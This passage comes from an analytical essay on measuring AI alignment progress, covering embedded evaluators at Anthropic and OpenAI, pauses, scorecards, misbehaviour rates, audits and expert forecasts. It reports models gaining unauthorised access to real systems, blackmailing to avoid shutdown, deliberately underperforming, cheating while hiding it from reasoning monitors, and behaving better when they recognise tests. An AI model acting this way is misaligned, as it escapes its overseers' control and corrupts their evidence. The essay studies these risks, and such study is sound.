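| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and monitoring | Covers only that run in the first phase |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

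Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic would rather let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions, and it thinks these assessors should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic provides the METR employees' equipment and workspace.

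METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report based on deep access, came out on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The report states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

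Companies had held back much less from earlier reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and with a few exceptions the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing.

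The older terms were not necessarily better. Jurkovic and colleagues had fewer secrets to reveal because they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. Deeper access lets an assessor reach better conclusions but leaves the public less able to check them. This would be more dangerous if readers couldn't tell that information was missing, but under the new terms METR can disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether it mattered, as it also does in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

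OpenAI's assessors have a similar right, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats it as essential to the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unflattering. Apollo's team of six would put in about two person-years of work if all of them worked full time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most specific about its terms. Transluce will read the models' raw written reasoning, transcripts of earlier tests, and documents arguing that the models are safe. It takes no payment, but OpenAI has to approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publicly report what access OpenAI refused. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full findings.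 Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule is awkward because it comes soon after a dispute about how staff talked to METR.

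OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learnt informally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. In September the company had published seven principles for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This is normal practice for security flaws, but a company could use it to delay bad news.

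Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's work looks like a contractor's. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that a developer has tried to buy may still do honest work, but it has a financial interest in the developer's opinion of it.

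*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and lacks the legal powers of bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared embedded assessors.

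None of these assessors can stop a training run or a release, just as NASA's outside reviewers could not stop a launch, so their influence depends on publicity and on the companies' willingness to listen. Over the next year, an observer could track how many access requests companies refuse, how much of the evidence behind each conclusion is public, and how many recommendations the companies carry out.

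*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies because auditors need something definite to check. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Smallpox commissioners, by contrast, knew what a case looked like. Even an assessor with perfect access to an AI company would have to rely heavily on judgement, which makes it more important for others to see the evidence.

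### Promises and pauses

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train more dangerous models unless it already had adequate safeguards, which meant it would have to pause if safety work fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3 of the policy. It now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

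Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that promises by one company made little sense when competitors were racing ahead. *TIME* also reported that Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Dickens sees the change as proof that the company's commitments can't be trusted, and as part of a pattern of developers deleting promises that prove hard to keep.

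Kaplan's reason is plausible, since a pause by one company might only let a less careful one take the lead. Amodei later supported a slowdown that other companies would join, which is consistent with that reason. But the same competition existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment that lapses once it becomes hard to keep is a very weak indicator, because it matters most when it is hard to keep.

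Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Axios reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing some of its reinforcement learning to improve safety.

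OpenAI also abandoned the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

OpenAI halted work for safety reasons as recently as September 2026, which is more reassuring than any written policy. But a pause is also a sign that something went wrong, and the two pauses together lasted less than four weeks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether OpenAI fixed the underlying problem or kept adjusting the model until it passed the tests. They also don't know how often the company went ahead despite similar doubts.

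### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, combines many of these indicators in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, information sharing and governance. The experts used public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or slightly worse. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent extreme risks from very capable AI.

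On a scale where an A is worth four points, Anthropic's score rose from 2.64 in July 2025 to 2.67 in December, and OpenAI's from 2.10 to 2.31. The institute changed some of the indicators and reviewers in between, so such small changes in score mean little.

Like the Global Health Security Index, it gives credit for published policies, which may not predict what happens in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI, which received the highest grades in 2025, were responsible for the best-documented incidents of 2026. That could mean the grades are worthless, or it could reflect that both companies run some of the most capable models and disclose more than most of their rivals. A fair test would have to count incidents the same way at every company, whether or not the company reported them.

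## AI alignment: measures of technical progress

Budgets, policies and grades describe how AI companies work, but they don't measure whether alignment methods are succeeding. Alignment researchers have no agreed definition of a case of misalignment, and no theory that connects a model's test score to what a much more capable system would do. In contrast, smallpox eradication staff could count cases, and fusion physicists can calculate a triple product that theory links to energy gain.

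Researchers have some partial measures of technical progress in AI alignment. They can record how often models misbehave, how often auditors find deliberately planted flaws, how much of a model's inner workings anyone can explain, and how much its written reasoning reveals.

### Rates of misbehaviour

Developers increasingly test new models with automated audits. One AI model plays the user and invents a situation, the model under test responds, and another model grades the transcript for behaviour such as lying. Anthropic released a tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025 and tried it on 14 models with 111 starting scenarios.

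Several measured rates of misbehaviour in AI models have fallen. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) measured how often OpenAI's o3 model secretly withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. After o3 was trained to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests unlike those in the training. In conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from its successor, GPT-5.

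A rate means little unless readers know where it was measured. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

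Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth among transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

| Where people looked | Incidents | Rate |
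| --- | --- | --- |
| 43 runs of the British test | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests that Anthropic thought might have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. A developer could lower its rate just by adding harmless transcripts to the total.

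The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find the missing transcripts until August, while assembling material for METR. Preparing material for outsiders improved the search, as preparing for certification did in the smallpox campaign.

People also disagree about what counts as a case. In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress such incidents resulted from the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and had later walked this back. Two honest reviewers could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model had bad goals or simply believed its instructions.

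### Finding planted flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws a model has, so a search for them can't produce a success rate. Researchers get around this by training a flaw into a model and asking other people to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers and hide that it was doing so. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective, but a fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not.

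Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents. A single agent solved it in about 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The auditing agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

Abilities that a model deliberately hides are harder to detect. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute trained some models to deliberately underperform on certain tests. A second team could not reliably tell these models from honest ones. Further training consistently brought out the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding ability.

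A clean audit is stronger evidence of safety when the detection rate is higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they would catch such a flaw 90% of the time, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, a clean audit lowers the chance only to about 7%.

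The same calculation is valid only if natural flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones, which nobody has shown. The studies also used different models and flaws, so comparing their results doesn't show whether auditors are improving faster than flaws are getting harder to find. Using a fixed set of planted flaws would solve this only temporarily, because developers could train their auditing tools on that set.

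### Explaining what happens inside

A modern model consists of billions of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out how those numbers produce its behaviour. In 2025 an Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that its methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even for those prompts, the methods captured only part of what the model was doing.

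Another measure is how much worse a model performs when researchers replace some of its internal activity with their simplified description of it. When OpenAI researchers did this with GPT-4 in 2024, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Neither figure has become a regular series, and the researchers best placed to produce one have changed their aims. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team, which used to aim mainly at fully understanding how models work, now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text look more promising. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main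 defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) described it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

These decisions suggest that full understanding will not arrive in time. They are less clearly a bad sign for alignment, since good managers drop approaches that aren't working, as Los Alamos dropped the gun-type plutonium bomb. But two of the leading teams have now moved in the same direction, which leaves fewer people on an approach that might have worked if others failed.

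### Readable reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to check this text for signs of trouble. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Reading a model's written reasoning can make its misbehavior much easier to detect. In a 2025 OpenAI study of a model that cheated on programming tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, compared with about 60% for one that saw only the model's actions. But models don't always write down what influenced their answers. When Anthropic researchers added hints to questions that year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

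By late 2026 this indicator was getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the institute's pre-release model tests. It also states that "alignment is not solved".

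In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that oversight was likely to erode unless people intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many of the properties the team was tracking had weakened, some faster than it had anticipated. Few claims about alignment have gone through even this simple test of making a forecast and then collecting the data. The test would be stronger if a different team had done the checking.

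Developers can also spoil the measure by training on it, which is another instance of Goodhart's law. The OpenAI study found that penalising a model for writing about cheating taught it to keep cheating without saying so. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. Mowshowitz highlights this disclosure in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

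When a model's reasoning is less readable, people are less likely to notice if it is misaligned, so a low rate of detected misbehaviour is weaker evidence of safety, even if the model is no less aligned.

### Safety scores that track capability

A safety score can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested how common this was.

One study collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. It combined each model's scores into a single capability score, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models, about three-quarters of it. It then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings matched.

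| Safety measure | What a good score is supposed to show | Approximate correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids popular misconceptions | 0.8 |
| MT-Bench | The model gives answers people prefer | 0.8 |
| Calibration error | The model's confidence matches its accuracy | 0.2 |
| WMDP | The model lacks knowledge useful for building weapons | −0.9 |

Scores on TruthfulQA and MT-Bench would probably have risen as models became more capable, even without any safety research. A company could then advertise ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. Vaccination coverage in Java was a similarly misleading measure, since it looked good while smallpox continued to spread.

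A safety benchmark score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate, since a model that knows more does repeat fewer misconceptions. But the score can't show whether alignment is keeping up with capability. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, because random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero.

Some of the same researchers followed this up in 2025 with MASK, a test that separates honesty from knowledge. It establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. Automated audits have a similar advantage over fixed sets of questions, because a model can't pass them just by knowing more facts, though it may be able to pass by recognizing that it is being tested.

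### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

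Models also mention, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. In Apollo Research's tests of deception, Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 22% of cases and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 58%. Sonnet 4.5 deceived less often than earlier models, but Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because it recognised the tests. After a short trial of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Apollo thought this problem would keep it from learning much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

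AI models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. When Schoen and colleagues altered the reasoning of OpenAI's models, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were in a test and more often if they didn't. When Anthropic reduced the activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, misbehaviour increased in some tests.

Suppose a model recognises 58% of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves in 2% of all tests, it misbehaves in about 4.8% (2 ÷ 0.42) of the ones it doesn't recognise. The true correction could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. It could also be smaller, because the far-fetched scenarios that provoke misbehaviour are the easiest to recognise.

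A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In the four hacking incidents, Claude had been given good reason to think that real computers were part of a simulation. A model that behaves recklessly whenever it thinks nothing is at stake will sometimes do so when its actions have real consequences.

### METR's review of the risk report

Developers combine these measures into an overall judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, blog post, 2026).

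Anthropic argues, in part, that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers tried to train misaligned models, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic says each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

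That is reasonable if the four could not all be wrong for the same reason. But models that have learnt to behave well whenever they recognise a test could mislead Anthropic both in its current tests and in its experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of this part of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that were left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring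 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR was judging the argument more than the models. The review still greatly changes what the low rating means, because if the methods would probably have given a riskier model the same rating, the rating is weak evidence about alignment.

Safety that depends on limited capability also disappears as models improve. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks from automated AI research, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for it.

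### The optimists' reply

Optimists can point out that measured behaviour has improved and that researchers keep catching flaws. The drop in deception from o3 to GPT-5 is some of their best evidence, because OpenAI measured it on conversations that resemble real use and so contain fewer signs of a test.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* collects several arguments of this kind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because further speculative alignment work seemed pointless, argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each mistake, since no single new model will be far enough ahead to take over. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the company can improve its safeguards step by step along with its models. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, values deliberately misaligned models because researchers can practise on them.

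According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time outside testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still broke every system they tried, and the result concerns people misusing a model, which is related to but different from a model pursuing its own goals. But it's a good kind of measure, because skilled opponents produced it and hours can be compared from year to year.

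The 2026 incidents support both sides. Anthropic found and investigated its four hacking incidents and published the results, but one had gone unnoticed for seven months.

Leike accepts that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman. Hubinger agrees that the crucial difficulty will be overseeing systems smarter than people. The optimists' evidence therefore supports the claim that current methods improve current models, but it gives much less reason to expect the improvement to continue. Fusion's triple product also rose quickly until 1995, when its progress slowed.

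### What a trustworthy measure would need

A trustworthy measure would start with a written definition of an incident, precise enough that reviewers working independently usually agree. Reviewers would also need to estimate how many incidents they miss, which an outsider could test by hiding 100 invented incidents in a company's logs. If reviewers found 60 of these and 12 real incidents, the total number of real incidents would be about 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20, provided that the real and invented ones were equally easy to find.

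Alignment tests would have to look like real use. In late 2025 OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply and had a new model answer instead. Models were less likely to recognise these as tests than they were with artificial scenarios, and the results helped predict how often problems would appear after release. The method is harder to apply to agents that change things in the real world, and past conversations contain few chances for a model to cause a catastrophe.

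Detecting rare failures requires very large samples. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent runs, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 3,000 failures over ten million tasks.

Outsiders should keep some tests secret, so that developers can't train models to pass them, and should use the same definitions for years. If a measure repeatedly predicted the behaviour of more capable models, it would be reasonable to place some trust in its prediction for the next model.

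Other technical progress would not be enough if people could no longer tell good AI behaviour from bad. Researchers can study this problem by having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how the success of such supervision changed with the gap in ability across four games. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, the weaker side succeeded an estimated 52% of the time in a debate game but only about 10% of the time when it had to spot a flaw hidden in computer code.

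This is the closest alignment has come to a measure like fusion's triple product, since it relates something researchers can measure now to the oversight they will need later. But the results differ widely even between simple games, and nobody knows how large the gap will be when that oversight is needed.

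## Expert judgements of whether alignment is on track

No existing measure reliably predicts the behavior of AI models much more capable than today's, so people who want an overall verdict on alignment usually ask experts. Experts can consider things that aren't captured in any score, such as how carefully a team thinks about what might go wrong. But even experts who know the field well disagree widely.

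### Yudkowsky's checklist

When an expert writes down what a well-run effort would look like, other people can check actual efforts against that description. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists six requirements for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as people. Yudkowsky wrote the list in November 2017, and his colleagues published it five years later.

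| Requirement | What Yudkowsky counts as adequate |
| --- | --- |
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Closure | Everyone agrees to keep research secret, and staff see only what they need |
| Security | Major governments could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put not destroying humanity ahead of their other plans |
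| Alignment mindset | Someone with proven, deep insight into alignment leads the technical work and can overrule almost anyone |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, commented in 2022 that no project was anywhere near adequate on all six. The last requirement clearly isn't met in 2026. *Have we already lost?*, an essay from April, describes Anthropic's best models as competitive with OpenAI's, so neither company can be two years ahead.

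Yudkowsky derived the list from a scenario rather than from past projects. He expected that for at least a year, developers would have a system they couldn't yet make safe, and that a thief could remove its safeguards and destroy the world. Secrecy is vital in that scenario, but in others it may do more harm than good because it also keeps out independent reviewers.

The alignment mindset is even harder to use as an indicator. Yudkowsky thought that people without it might not recognise it in others. He also thought that a new project would in practice have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, though he didn't rule out a project led by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If he was right, most outside observers can't tell whether a project meets this requirement.

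### Dickens's comparison with Apollo

Michael Dickens's argument of March 2026 relies on things that anyone can look up. It has roughly four steps:

1. When people solve a hard, dangerous problem on purpose, they work as Apollo's engineers did, running simulation after simulation and planning for remote possibilities.
2. The people building advanced AI don't work like that.
3. If they solve alignment in time, it will therefore be because they got lucky.
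4. Luck is too unreliable to put the chance of human extinction below 25%.

Dickens supports the second step with more than a dozen observations but admits spending little time justifying them. Several were already doubtful in March or have changed since.

| Dickens's observation | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Every company gets failing safety grades in almost every category | True of the scorecard Dickens cites, but the Future of Life Institute's experts gave two companies a C+ |
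| Capabilities get more than 100 times as much investment as safety | True only on a narrow definition of safety |
| Companies delete commitments that prove hard to keep | Anthropic did so in February, but OpenAI has since paused training and shelved a model |
| Companies recklessly give AI access to the internet | OpenAI removed live access from frontier training, and Anthropic from internal evaluations, but only after incidents |
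| Companies make staff promise not to criticise them | OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2024 that they would release most or all former staff |
| Companies do little to justify their optimism in public | Less true, since Anthropic publishes risk reports and let METR publish a critical review |
| Companies plan to use AI to solve alignment | Still true, and senior researchers defend the plan |

Dickens points out that cryptographers typically spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it. By contrast, OpenAI shelved one model in September over alignment problems and released its successor in November.

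The first step is weaker. It generalises from Apollo, a famous success, and contrasts it with the response to COVID-19, which also produced vaccines in under a year. Disorder is common in efforts that succeed. Apollo wasn't always careful, and a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in 1967. The bomb project looked close to failure in June 1944, the smallpox campaign nearly ran out of money in India, and Congress gave the American government an F for its Y2K repairs 19 months before the deadline.

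But the bomb project's troubles were mostly technical. Its leaders had almost unlimited money, several routes to a bomb and a government determined to have one. Dickens complains mainly that AI companies don't take the problem seriously enough, and the untidy successes are little evidence against that. The people behind those successes also had many chances to correct their mistakes, which developers of superintelligent AI may not have.

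The 25% figure needs more support than the list provides. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate of extinction, which is odds of 9 to 1 in favour of survival. To reach 25%, or 3 to 1, they would have to believe that what Dickens describes is three times as likely in worlds that fail as in worlds that succeed. This is plausible, but nobody has counted cases. Many of the observations also share a cause, competition between companies, so they aren't independent evidence.

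A commenter replied that an AI takeover need not mean extinction. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. When asked about dates, Dickens accepted that the risk could be below 25% if superintelligence were 30 years away. Dickens guesses that the chance of extinction is 80% if developers build superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

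### The case for succeeding anyway

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already disputed the pessimism about luck in 2023. He described how people might avoid catastrophe without preparing adequately, which he called "success without dignity". In his scenario, developers use fairly crude methods, such as accurate feedback in training and AI systems that check one another. These methods happen to work well enough for the first systems with roughly human ability, and developers then use those systems to improve alignment and security before anyone builds something more dangerous.

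Karnofsky was describing a possibility and did not think it justified complacency. Events since then fit the early part of his story fairly well. *Have we already lost?* reports that "wing-it style alignment and control" has gone further than some people expected.

Anthropic's Jan Leike has more direct evidence. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls writing a worried internal memo in early 2025. Companies had begun to train models much more heavily by trial and error, and several of the resulting models lied or cheated. But in Anthropic's automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still.

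Simple remedies were often enough. Anthropic added training examples aimed at behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and the rate of this behaviour in its tests fell to essentially zero. It also removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much better at recognising tests. The finished model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned, whereas a model that behaved well only because it knew it was being watched would be expected to become more misaligned.

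This is good evidence that developers can fix problems they have identified, but weaker evidence about problems nobody has looked for. The British hacking test in which Claude affected real people came seven months after Leike's essay.

### Dalrymple's change of mind

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, has lowered his estimate of AI risk more than almost anyone. He ran a £59 million British government programme that aimed to contain untrusted AI and use only outputs that came with mathematical proofs of safety. In 2022 he put the chance of doom above 70%. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. By July he put the chance of doom below 5%.

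Dalrymple explains why in a dialogue, Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*. A program such as AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, can become very capable without learning anything about human values. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives it a fairly good idea of what people mean by goodness. Dalrymple thinks this puts current models in "the right basin", so that a model improving itself from this starting point would tend to become better aligned, as a ball inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom.

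The argument depends on the philosophical claim that different minds would come to share certain values if they reflected for long enough. Someone who doubts this has less reason to expect self-improvement to go well.

The rest of his evidence comes from questioning each new model himself since GPT-2 to see whether it was becoming wise. In 2025, some of the answers began to satisfy him. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he calls this evidence so empirical "that I can't even transfer the evidence", and urges people to try it themselves.

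To move from 75% to 5% by Bayes' rule, he would need evidence 57 times as likely in a safe world as in a doomed one. Private conversations could hardly provide evidence that strong, because a model trained on human writing might sound wise regardless of how it would act with real power. Either his earlier estimate was too high for the evidence he had then, or his current one is too low.

Dalrymple's figure also isn't comparable with most others. He considers it inevitable that biological humans will gradually lose power to AI, and doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Many surveys count permanent human disempowerment as a catastrophe, so by their definition his answer might be close to 100%.

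### Hubinger's case that the hard part is still to come

In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agreed that current models are mostly well aligned but was more pessimistic. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that researchers haven't yet encountered the problems that are expected to make alignment hard.

One reason is that people will have to oversee systems smarter than they are. Today a person can read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Once the work is too complicated for that, nobody will have correct answers to train the model on.

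Another concern is that a model may behave well for the wrong reasons, and so behave badly where nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger gave probabilities for three ways this could become catastrophic.

| Possible source of misalignment | Hubinger's estimate, early 2024 | Late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Trial-and-error training that brings out a bad character the model learned from text | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
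| Training on long tasks that reward gaining money or influence | 20–25% | Hardly encountered |

Only the smallest of the three dangers has clearly shrunk. Hubinger doesn't combine his estimates, but if the dangers were independent and each probability was at the middle of its range, the chance that at least one would be catastrophic would have been about 37% in 2024. Lowering only the smallest would bring this to about 34%, so the good news so far has little effect on the overall risk his estimates imply.

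He expected future models to hide bad intentions better, partly because existing models were already getting better at recognising tests. Models' reasoning became less readable during 2026, which makes that worry more pressing.

For the third danger, Dalrymple points to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business for a long time. Training a model to do well at such a task would reward it for acquiring resources and protecting itself. Andon Labs, which runs the test, has found that Claude behaves ruthlessly in these simulations. Dalrymple blames a training technique that teaches Claude to treat tests as games in which breaking rules is fine. If he is right, the mistake behind this behaviour can be corrected, but a developer's fix for one problem also caused another.

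A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* objected that researchers do have evidence about the hard part, because today's models show that an intelligent system need not pursue a goal ruthlessly. This would have surprised many people ten years ago. Hubinger would presumably reply that developers have done little of the training he expects to produce ruthless systems.

### How hard is hard?

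Leike and Hubinger work at the same company and largely agree about current models. They disagree mainly about how hard the rest of the problem will be. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of possible difficulty that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

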